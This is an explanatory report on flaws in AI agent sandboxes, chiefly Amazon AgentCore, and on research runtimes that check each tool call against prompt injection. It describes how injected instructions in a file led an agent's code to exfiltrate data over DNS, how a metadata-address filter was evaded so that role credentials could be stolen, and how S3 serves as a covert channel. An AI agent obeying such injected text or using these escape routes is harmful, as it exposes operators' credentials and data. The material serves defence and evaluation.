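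### How common the flaws are, and whether anyone used them

An advisory shows that a flaw existed, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone exploited it. For all three CVEs, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded the exploitation status as "none". CISA made the Cortex entry 11 minutes after Snowflake published the CVE record, the OpenClaw entry an hour after publication, and the Codex entry the next day, so these entries can't reflect attacks discovered later.

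The Cortex entry may have been wrong even when it was written. CISA's scale has a separate value for flaws with a public demonstration, and PromptArmor had published one a month earlier. For Codex, OpenCVE (2025) adds that the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that a statistical model put the chance of exploitation below 1%. The catalogue includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and the model's figure is a prediction. Neither PromptArmor nor Unit 42 reports looking for past victims.

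Counting advisories wouldn't show how common these flaws are either. AgentCore's default role has no CVE, so a count would leave it out. A count would include OpenClaude's flag, which an advisory calls a vulnerability, but not the similar flag in Claude Code. Researchers also choose which products to examine, and open-source runtimes are easier to inspect. In July 2026, Pillar Security, which published Fogel's article, released a series on sandbox escapes in coding agents. The series makes it likely that more such flaws remain undiscovered, but it doesn't show what share of runtimes have one.

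## Disclosed flaws: cloud credentials and network access inside agent sandboxes

Starting in September 2025, researchers at three security companies found that sandboxed code in Amazon's AgentCore service could collect cloud credentials and send data out. A 2025 ChatGPT flaw exposed the same kind of credential, but the request came from OpenAI's own server rather than from sandboxed code.

### What a metadata service is for

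A program on a rented cloud machine needs credentials to use the provider's other services, such as file storage. Cloud providers supply them through a metadata service, a local network address where software on the machine can look up the machine's configuration and get temporary credentials. This avoids saving a password on the machine's disk, where every copy of the disk would contain it. The operator gives the machine a role, and the provider issues new credentials for that role before the old ones expire.

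The address is in a range that routers do not forward traffic to, so a request to it goes no further than the computer hosting the virtual machine, which answers it. Nobody can reach a machine's metadata service from the internet, and the same address gives a different answer on every machine. The first version of Amazon's service required no password because any request it received had come from the machine itself.

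This identifies the machine but not the program, so a web server, a maintenance script and code that a language model wrote a second ago all get the same credentials if they run on the same machine. That was tolerable when the machine's owner chose all its software. In an agent's sandbox, the model writes much of the software and may be following instructions from a stranger's web page.

### What the session token stops

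The older danger was server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. Many web applications fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to preview a linked page. If the user supplies the metadata address and the application doesn't check it, the server requests credentials from its own metadata service and may return them to the user. The server is then a confused deputy, because an outsider is using its position on the network.

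Version 2 of Amazon's service makes this harder by adding a session token. A program now needs two steps:

1. It sends a PUT request, a type that web applications rarely use to fetch pages, and receives a token that lasts for a limited time.
2. It sends an ordinary GET request for the data it wants, with the token in a header, which is a labelled line that accompanies the request.

In a typical SSRF flaw, the attacker controls only the request's address. The server sends a GET request with headers its programmers chose, so the attacker can't request a token or attach one. This protection is weaker if the application also lets outsiders choose the request's method and headers.

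Code already running on the machine can build its own requests, so it can complete both steps, as legitimate software routinely does. The token therefore doesn't separate trusted code from untrusted code.

AgentCore's Browser tool, which gives an agent a web browser in a microVM, is a borderline case. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by the security company BeyondTrust, explains that a web page open in this browser can't get a token because browsers block PUT requests to another site unless that site allows them. But a program outside the microVM controls the browser and can alter requests before they leave. BeyondTrust used such a program to read the browser's credentials while version 2 was in force.

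### When OpenAI's own server made the request

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user tailors to a particular purpose. Its "Actions" feature lets it call outside services at addresses its creator supplies. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, the security engineer Jacob Krut found that OpenAI did not properly validate those addresses. This let him make ChatGPT's server query the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and obtain an access token for the server's identity there. The token could have given him access to the Azure infrastructure beneath ChatGPT. Krut said OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly.

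The runtime made the request from its own place on the network, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped. The fix is to give the runtime the connection checks that Grida requires for a "fetch" tool.

AgentCore has a smaller exposure of this kind, in which the damage would stay within one session. Each microVM in AgentCore Runtime, the part of the service that hosts the agent's own program, contains a server that manages the session and offers shell access. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that an agent's network tools may reach this server at the machine's local address. AWS tells customers to filter addresses in the tool.

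### Credentials in every network mode

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code in a microVM with one of three network modes. Public mode allows access to the whole internet. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a network the customer controls. Sandbox mode was originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

The research in Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* started from the fact that, despite that promise, code in sandbox mode could still use Amazon's file storage service, S3, under the interpreter's role. The role's credentials therefore had to be somewhere inside the microVM, and the metadata service was the obvious place to look.

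The first attempts to query the metadata service failed because AgentCore rejected any code containing the metadata address or part of the usual path. Sonrai Security got past this filter with code that assembled the address as it ran, so the forbidden text never appeared in what the filter read, and collected the credentials. Lists of safe shell commands fail for much the same reason. A reliable filter would have blocked the network connection, which is the same however the code writes the address.

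The credentials also worked outside the sandbox. Code in the microVM couldn't reach the AWS service that reports which role a caller is using, but Sonrai Security could call it from another computer with the copied credentials. Sandbox mode limited where code could send requests but didn't change the role's permissions, so anyone who copied the credentials out could use permissions that the code inside couldn't. Sonrai didn't need a special channel to copy them, because the interpreter returned them as the code's ordinary output.

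Amazon replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role's permissions. It also published a page of advice, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that in every network mode, any code or person inside the microVM can get the role's credentials.

In November 2025, Unit 42 reported a separate problem with the metadata service, which answered requests without a session token, as the first version of Amazon's service had. Unit 42 called this a critical regression for AgentCore Runtime, because one SSRF flaw in an agent's program would have exposed the credentials for the agent's role. It did not count this as a vulnerability in the Code Interpreter, where anyone who can run code could get a token anyway.

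Since 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents accept only version 2 requests. New tools are also limited to version 2 in accounts that had not used these services before that date. In other accounts, the Browser and Code Interpreter tools apparently still accept both versions by default. Owners of older agents can require version 2 through a setting described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. The setting selects the version but does not turn off the metadata service.

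### Name lookups that left the sandbox

Code running in sandbox mode could communicate with the outside through Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which made any stolen credentials and private files it held more useful to an attacker.

A program looks up a domain name's address by sending a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who can therefore see the name. Code can hide data in that name, and the owner can hide instructions in the reply. The program never connects to the owner's server, so a rule that blocks connections to that server doesn't stop the exchange.

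BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated this by hiding instructions in a spreadsheet file. An agent read the file and wrote code that followed the instructions. The code ran in sandbox mode and ordinary connections failed, but it still took commands from the researchers' server and sent back invented customer records and keys from S3. BeyondTrust notes that hostile code could also arrive in one of the interpreter's more than 270 third-party packages, without anyone manipulating the model.

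BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it three days later. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November, then withdrew it "due to other factors". On 23 December it told BeyondTrust that it would instead change the documentation, which came to describe sandbox mode as having "limited external network access". BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Amazon blocked the route on 15 April.

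Unit 42 had found the same route in a different way. The metadata service contained a link for uploading logs to Amazon-owned storage, which suggested that some traffic had to leave the sandbox. Unit 42 then tested name lookups, and its own server received them. Amazon confirmed that it used the link for its logs and that the link allowed uploads to only one location.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, checked the result on 26 April. In sandbox mode, external domain names no longer resolved, and code could connect to only one of the four Amazon services he tried, S3. In VPC mode, external domain names did resolve, even though his private network had no route to the internet. The network's default resolver looks up any name, whether or not a program can connect to it.

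Amazon had recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation, and had told Unit 42 that customers could also add a DNS firewall, which restricts the names that programs may look up. After April, a customer who used VPC mode without the firewall would have had less protection from DNS leaks than one who stayed in sandbox mode. When Gebala added a firewall that allowed only Amazon's names, the same code could no longer look up outside names. He tested one account in one region and sent no data out, but he changed only the firewall between the two runs, so the comparison is good evidence that the firewall works.

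### A storage service open to everyone

The DNS fix left S3 as another way out of the sandbox. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code in sandbox mode could read and write S3 storage areas, called buckets, that belonged to other organisations. The code didn't need a role, because a public bucket accepts requests without credentials and a private one accepts a pre-signed link, which contains temporary permission from the bucket's owner. An attacker can therefore create a bucket and use it to send commands to the sandbox and receive stolen data. GitLab's list of recommended domains has the same weakness because it includes S3.

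Sonrai Security's result also shows that a narrow role for the interpreter would not prevent a leak through S3. Gebala, who had not tested such a leak, had assumed that it would, because he thought the role would need permission to use the attacker's bucket.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability. Amazon documents the access to S3 and can't know which buckets each customer needs, and a new restriction could break existing work. Customers can close the route by using VPC mode and connecting to S3 through an endpoint, a private gateway whose policy can list the permitted buckets. The route stays open if that policy allows requests to every bucket.

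Amazon's current documentation fits these findings. AWS's *Resource management* says sandbox mode has limited external access and lists S3 as a service it can reach. It no longer mentions name lookups. Amazon also offers an automatic compliance check, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses public or sandbox mode, so only VPC mode counts as private under that check.

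AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* don't list the token default under February 2026 or the DNS fix under April, so the exact dates come from the researchers' accounts. Sonrai Security and Gebala both found that outside DNS lookups were blocked after the reported fix.

### What Amazon and the researchers call a flaw

Amazon said publicly of the DNS finding that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode had to reach S3, and programs needed DNS lookups to find S3's address. BeyondTrust argued that the lookups broke a clear promise of isolation. Amazon scored the finding's severity at 7.5 out of 10 but rewarded the researcher with a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

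Outside specialists also disagreed with Amazon's reassuring tone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio went further than BeyondTrust and argued that controls at the edge of a network are not enough for agents that run code. Jason Soroko of Sectigo concluded that if the behaviour was intentional, as Amazon said, customers with critical data had to leave sandbox mode themselves.

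BeyondTrust has the better case on DNS. A customer who read "complete isolation with no external access" had no reason to suspect that code could exchange messages with a stranger's server. The later fix also weakens Amazon's explanation, because Gebala could still connect to S3 after outside lookups stopped working. Connecting to S3 therefore required some name lookups, but not lookups of every name on the internet.

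Amazon's position on the metadata service is more reasonable. Code in the interpreter uses the role's credentials to reach S3, so it needs some way to get them, and Amazon now plainly warns customers about this access. The text filter is harder to explain, because if Amazon expected code to read the metadata, it had little reason to reject code that mentioned the address. The filter could also have led customers to believe that code couldn't get the credentials.

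Gebala notes that the DNS finding received no CVE number, because Amazon classed it as documented behaviour. Security teams that watch only for new CVEs would have missed it.

### When an interpreter can do more than its caller

The metadata service also lets people gain permissions without involving a model. Sonrai Security had shown earlier that anyone allowed to run code in an interpreter can use every permission of the interpreter's role. An analyst with no access to payroll files could collect the credentials of an interpreter that has access and read the files from elsewhere.

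BeyondTrust later found the same problem across AgentCore. One permission lets its holder run shell commands as root in an agent's microVM, without going through the model or its safety checks. Amazon's ready-made policy for full AgentCore access includes it. Someone who can also create agents or tools and assign roles to them can choose a role with the permissions they want.

AWS advises that a role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource. Let *U* be the set of those users and *P*(*x*) the set of things that *x* may do. The advice is then

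*P*(role) ⊆ *P*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*

An administrator can break this rule without changing the role. If everyone in *U* may read payroll and the administrator adds the analyst, who may not, the role can then read data that one of its callers cannot. Reviewers therefore have to check who can use an interpreter as well as what its role permits.

Prompt injection makes the condition stricter. A stranger who can steer the agent through a web page can in effect run code in the interpreter, and so belongs in *U*. That stranger has no permissions in the company's account, so only a role with no permissions satisfies the rule.

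Operators sometimes give an interpreter too much access by reusing a role written for another AgentCore component. The interpreter can take that role because all AgentCore components use the same AWS service name. BeyondTrust gives the example of a gateway, which may need to read stored passwords to connect agents to other services, whereas a code interpreter doesn't need to read them.

Misuse is also hard to detect afterwards. By default, AWS's audit log records the creation of an interpreter but not the calls that run code in it. If the log covers the service involved, it records actions taken with stolen credentials, but it lists them under the interpreter's identity, so they can look like the interpreter's normal work. Customers can turn on logging for the calls and, separately, for the submitted code.

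In October 2026, Amazon added session context keys for agents on the newer version of AgentCore Runtime. These keys let one policy restrict each session to its own data, even when many sessions share a role. But Amazon has also added a type of AgentCore hosting called Instances, in which several agents can share one machine. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, any code on that machine can read the credentials of every agent there. Each agent effectively has the combined permissions of them all, so AWS advises customers not to run agents with different permissions in the same session.

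### The same theft with two different roles

Suppose a company uses an interpreter to draw charts from sales files. One of the files contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them, and an attacker obtains the credentials of the interpreter's role. The company's account holds the sales files in one bucket, customer records and backups in two others, a database of orders in Amazon's DynamoDB, and a payment key and a database password in Amazon's Secrets Manager.

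The narrow role follows AWS's published sample policy, which permits reading and writing files in a single bucket. The broad role has the permissions that BeyondTrust found in the default role of AgentCore's starter toolkit: read access to every bucket and full access to DynamoDB and all secrets.

| What the account holds | With the narrow role, the attacker can | With the broad role, the attacker can |
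|---|---|---|
| Sales files | Read and overwrite them | Read them |
| Customer records and backups | Do nothing | Read them all |
| Order database | Do nothing | Read, change and delete orders |
| Payment key and database password | Do nothing | Read both |

The narrow role is worse in one respect, because it lets the attacker overwrite the sales files. The company can reduce this risk by keeping old versions of them, or by letting the role read from one folder and write to another. The sample policy doesn't allow listing the bucket's contents, so an attacker would have to know or guess the names of other files.

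The stolen secrets do the most lasting damage because the payment key and the database password work until somebody changes them, while the role's own credentials soon expire. The secrets may also give access to systems outside AWS. After a theft with the narrow role, the company has to check one bucket, but with the broad role it also has to replace every secret and find out who used the old ones.

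The network mode determines how much of this the attacker can do from inside the sandbox. Amazon says sandbox mode gives network access only to S3, so code in that mode could use the broad role to read the three buckets but not the database or the secrets. That restriction no longer applies once the attacker copies the credentials to another computer.

### Which repairs to make first

The repairs below are in order of how well they protect cloud credentials from an attacker who controls the code in the sandbox.

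| Rank | Repair | Failure it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No role | Theft of role credentials, through SSRF or by code inside | Leaks of files that are in the sandbox |
| 2 | Credential broker | Copying a credential and using it elsewhere | Misuse of the requests that the broker accepts |
| 3 | Narrow role | Access to data and services that the task doesn't need | Theft of the credentials, and misuse of what the role permits |
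| 4 | Blocked metadata address | Collection of credentials from the metadata service | Theft of the whole role's access if the block fails |
| 5 | Filtered DNS | Sending data out through name lookups | Leaks through S3, the code's output and other permitted routes |

The role is often easy to remove. The chart-drawing interpreter, for example, doesn't need one if the runtime copies the sales file into the microVM and collects the finished chart. BeyondTrust confirms that Code Interpreter and Browser tools can run without a role, which leaves no role credentials to steal. But agents on AgentCore Runtime or on Harness, Amazon's ready-made agent loop, must have a role.

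When code needs regular access to company data, a broker is the next best choice. Sonrai Security recommends replacing the interpreter with a fixed function behind AgentCore's gateway. The developer writes the permitted operations in advance, and the agent supplies only the parameters. For outside services such as Slack and GitHub, Amazon offers AgentCore Identity, which keeps their credentials out of the agent's code. Neither helps much if the sandbox also keeps a broad role, because an attacker can bypass the broker and use that role.

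A narrow role ranks above a blocked metadata address because it limits the damage even after credentials are stolen, while a block does nothing once it is bypassed. AgentCore tried to block the address with a weak text filter, and once Sonrai Security got past it, only the role's permissions limited what the credentials could reach. Operators who run their own sandboxes can block the address in the network, which is much stronger but also stops legitimate code from getting the credentials. Requiring version 2 of the metadata service does less than a block because it hinders only SSRF, but it is still worth doing for the agent's own program, where SSRF is the more likely danger.

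Filtered DNS comes last because an attacker may not need a hidden channel. Sonrai Security received the credentials as output, and a manipulated agent could send them through any other tool that sends messages.

If the most valuable thing in the sandbox is a confidential file, the ranking changes and network limits matter most, because code that already has the file can send it out without any role or credential. The operator then needs both a DNS filter to restrict name lookups and a list of permitted S3 buckets to restrict uploads, since neither control covers the other route.

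## Experiments: checking each tool call before it runs

Withholding a cloud role or filtering network traffic restricts everything in a sandbox in the same way. An agent that pays bills needs finer limits, because the tool that pays the electricity company can also pay a thief. Since 2025, researchers have built runtimes that authorise or block each tool call individually. They test these systems by hiding hostile instructions in the agent's data, then counting how often the attack works and how often the agent still finishes the user's task.

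### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel-booking and Slack accounts. Each test pairs an ordinary user task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo hides the attack where outside text normally appears, for instance in the body of an email. When the agent finishes, a program checks the accounts to see whether money moved or an email went out, so scoring doesn't rely on another model.

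The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the attack reaches its goal. Task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without attacks. Neither number means much alone, since a runtime that refused every call would stop every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a detector called PIGuard reduced attack success against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but also reduced task success from 89.5% to 54.4% when no attack was present.

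AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, with 629 attack pairs in one version and 949 in a newer one. Researchers also choose different models and attack texts. In the experiments below, attack success without a defence ranges from below 7% to 100%, so figures can safely be compared only within the same experiment.

### CaMeL fixes the plan, Progent writes a policy

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) plans the steps and the data flow between them from the user's request alone, and an interpreter then runs the plan. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels before passing the value to a tool. An instruction hidden in an email can change the text the agent handles, but it can't add a step to the plan.

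CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was OpenAI's o3 and that no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak information through the program's behaviour. One relies on an error that the attacker triggers.

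Developers have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's interpreter. Progent is easier to add because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
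3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The policy-writing model could also follow the hidden instruction and propose a rule that allows sending email. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that compares the old and new rules mathematically. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

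With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent still completed its tasks about as often on both. Progent also did better than simpler defences such as repeating the user's request after each tool call or scanning results with a detector. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks even without Progent, which reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

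These main tests imitated a careless user by having Progent approve every expansion automatically. Nobody could refuse a bad expansion, so the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success fell to zero.

### How AgentCap authorises one payment

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, treats every call the model proposes as an untrusted request. Their sample banking policy shows how it handles a payment. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the recipient. The model proposes a call to "send_money" with the recipient, the amount and a stated intent, "pay_bill". AgentCap then makes these checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

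1. **The agent.** AgentCap must not have suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour, and the agent's trust score must be at least 0.8.
2. **The request.** "send_money" must be in the operator's catalogue, and "pay_bill" must be one of the purposes the policy allows for it.
3. **The origin of protected arguments.** The policy marks the recipient as protected. AgentCap accepts a recipient that appears in the user's request or another trusted source, and refuses one that has appeared only in untrusted text.
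4. **The session.** The agent must already hold a valid capability for "get_balance", which the policy requires before any payment.
5. **Forbidden combinations.** The new capability must not belong to a group that the policy forbids the agent to hold together with one it already has.

If the request passes, AgentCap issues a signed capability for this agent, session, action and account. The capability permits one call and expires after 30 seconds. A separate gateway passes the call to the bank's tool only after checking the signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and confirming that the call matches the capability.

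Checking combinations of permissions helps prevent leaks through the model's context, because an operator can forbid an agent from having permission both to read private files and to send data out at the same time. If one agent delegates a capability to another, the action and account stay the same, and the time limit and number of calls cannot increase.

AgentCap doesn't trust the stated intent, because the model writes it. A model following a hidden instruction can label a theft "pay_bill", and the label will pass the second check. The thief's account number should then fail the third check because it came only from untrusted text. The intent still ties the capability to one approved purpose, so the agent can't use it for another.

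The trust score may cause a problem of its own. Under the default scoring and the sample policy, an attacker who can provoke one refused call can stop the agent from paying anyone for a long time. The score starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7. A normal result raises a score *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). A single refusal therefore lowers the starting score to 0.56, below the policy's threshold for payments, and the agent needs 79 normal results to get back to 0.8.

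### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 949 attack pairs and on the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of direct harm and data theft. The table shows results without a defence first, then with AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
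| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Task success under attack hardly changed on AgentDojo, partly because the agent can still finish its task after an attack is blocked. Without attacks, AgentCap lowered task success by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

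Issuing a capability, verifying it and checking a three-level delegation chain each took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds, and none of these steps calls a model.

Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o only made it give a misleading reply, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. AgentCap enforced its policy correctly in the last two cases, but the policy had gaps.

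### PACE runs two checks and lets one overrule the other

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both where the data in a tool call came from and whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that reviewing a tool before installation isn't enough. In their example, two email tools have identical code, but one comes with instructions for the model to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who looks only at the code can't tell them apart, so PACE runs its check after the model has proposed a specific message.

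It first freezes the proposed call so that its arguments can't change. Then it makes two checks:

- **The path check** keeps a graph of how data has moved during the session. It looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to a harmful effect, then for the cheapest way to cut that path. Because past calls can't be undone, it can only change or block the new one.
- **The authority check** lists what the call would do and compares each effect with the permissions that PACE derived from the user's request. Text that the model reads or writes can't add to those permissions.

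Li and colleagues prove that a strict version of PACE cuts every dangerous path in its graph if the tools' descriptions are complete and the blocks work as described. They tested a more lenient version, which can let a call through when the path check blocks it but the authority check approves it, so the proof doesn't cover every call in the experiments.

An experiment with some of the checks switched off shows why they relaxed it. The test used Qwen-3.8-27B on 198 AgentDojo cases and 60 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

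| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: task success | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks mainly by preventing the agent from doing its work. In the AgentDyn records, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or about 88%. An agent that reads outside text for most of its tasks will carry some of that text into most of its calls, so a rule against any path from outside text to a call is too broad. The authority check alone did nearly as well as the complete system on these two benchmarks, which suggests that PACE gets most of its protection from the simpler check of what the user authorised.

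The full tests covered eight benchmarks and three models: Qwen-3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-5.6-luna. Li and colleagues compared PACE with published defences that they ran themselves. Each comparison covered one group of attacks from one benchmark against one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 eligible comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. In the other three, the defence with the lower rate completed far fewer tasks than PACE.

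This count doesn't show the size of each win or how many attacks still succeeded. On the harder version of InjecAgent, PACE reduced the highest attack success rate against gpt-5.6-luna from 50.5% to 30.8%.

Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each cell below gives attack success for the group of attacks that worked best, then task success.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
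| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL's results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-5.6-luna are hard to reconcile with the claim that no attack in its threat model succeeded. The table is weak evidence that CaMeL's guarantee failed, because the two tests used different models and attack texts, and a competing team set up CaMeL for the later one. But it does show that a defence's published figures may not hold when another team tests it.

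PACE reduced task success by at most 2.92 percentage points on any full benchmark, and raised it by 8 to 14 points on WASP, which tests web agents. On the smaller AgentDyn test, however, task success fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. That sample had a different mix of tasks, so an operator with similar tasks could see success fall by far more than three points. PACE makes its decisions without extra model calls, and its path calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

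### Permissions that outlast their purpose

AgentCap's payment capability expires after 30 seconds, but a fixed time limit doesn't suit access to a file that a coding agent needs until it finishes one step of its work. Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO to withdraw this kind of permission before it becomes "lingering authority".

Before the task, someone writes a contract that lists the files available at the start, the extra files the agent may request and the events that end each extra permission. If the agent requests a listed file, PORTICO issues a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file, for its permitted uses and under the current grant. The agent can use the handle from its next turn. PORTICO runs the tests itself instead of relying on the model's report. Once they pass, it removes the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

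Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO blocked it in all ten runs, while the other version allowed it every time. In a separate scripted test of six forbidden late writes, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version blocked none. These results are close to what the designs guarantee, so they mainly confirm that the code works. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission.

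In broader tests with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, PORTICO prevented more violations than a fixed list of permitted tools and paths but completed fewer coding tasks. On 17 scenarios designed to lead the agent to take unsafe actions, PORTICO allowed no violations, while the fixed list allowed them in 82% of runs and an ordinary sandbox in 86%. On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra files, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, compared with 97% for the fixed list. A version of PORTICO that could not grant extra permissions completed only 21%.

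Withdrawing permissions too early can also prevent legitimate work. In 42 further combinations of contract and model on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a permission before the agent had finished with it, and some had no trusted way to restore it. Each grant also uses one of the agent's turns, because requesting a file doesn't open it.

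PORTICO has to work out what a shell command will do before it can check the command against the contract. It sorts commands by the files, network addresses and other resources they involve. If it can't classify a command, it denies it or asks for explicit approval. This is safer than guessing, but it has the same weakness as a list of safe commands. AgentDojo mostly avoids this problem by giving agents narrow functions such as sending an email, so good results there are weak evidence about agents with a general shell.

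### Who wrote the policies

AgentCap's policies were written by people who had read the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the evaluation and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts, but they knew what work the agent would need to do. An operator whose users can ask for anything doesn't know that in advance.

With GPT-4o and no attacks, AgentCap completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks and Progent completed 68.0%. Under attack, they completed 74.9% and 59.6%. Progent's policies were written by a model that was given one request at a time, and they often blocked legitimate arguments that they did not cover. The gap therefore reflects differences in both enforcement and who wrote the rules.

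*Bounded Agents* (2026) removes part of that difference by comparing Progent with another permission system on the same model, using handwritten policies for both. Neither system allowed a successful attack, and their task completion rates under attack were similar. Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, while the other system completed 58.8% and 86.7%.

PACE uses ordinary code instead of a model to derive permissions from each request, so hostile text can't trick a model into writing a bad policy. Li and colleagues still had to write policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark. They based these on public interfaces, task formats and development tests, and finalized them before the final runs.

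PORTICO's zero violations need the most caution, because in the main tests the same contract both enforced the limits and defined violations. If a contract wrongly permitted a file, PORTICO would allow access and the score would record no violation. Santos-Grueiro used separate scoring files for the tests of late misuse. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would agree on one.

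Even a short policy can contain a mistake that is hard to spot. AgentCap includes a tool that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the tool found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another rule forbade. That error only blocks work, so users would probably notice it sooner than an excessive permission.

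### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests using attack texts written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences, which trained models to resist injections or used detectors to find them, also looked strong in such tests. When Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to twelve of those earlier defences, the attacks succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them.

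A fixed rule should be harder to defeat, because persuading the model doesn't change what the rule allows. The model that updates Progent's policy is a weaker point. When Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on that model and approved every update, attack success rose only marginally.

Narisetty and colleagues tested the idea again with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to make harmful actions look pre-approved succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That low figure could reflect a poor attack, since the disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind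 and describe their results as preliminary.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a system that enforces rules while the model is producing its output. When language models chose the policies, adaptive attacks succeeded in around 10% of AgentDojo's banking scenarios but failed on its other three sets of tasks. No adaptive attacks succeeded when the policy was fixed beforehand.

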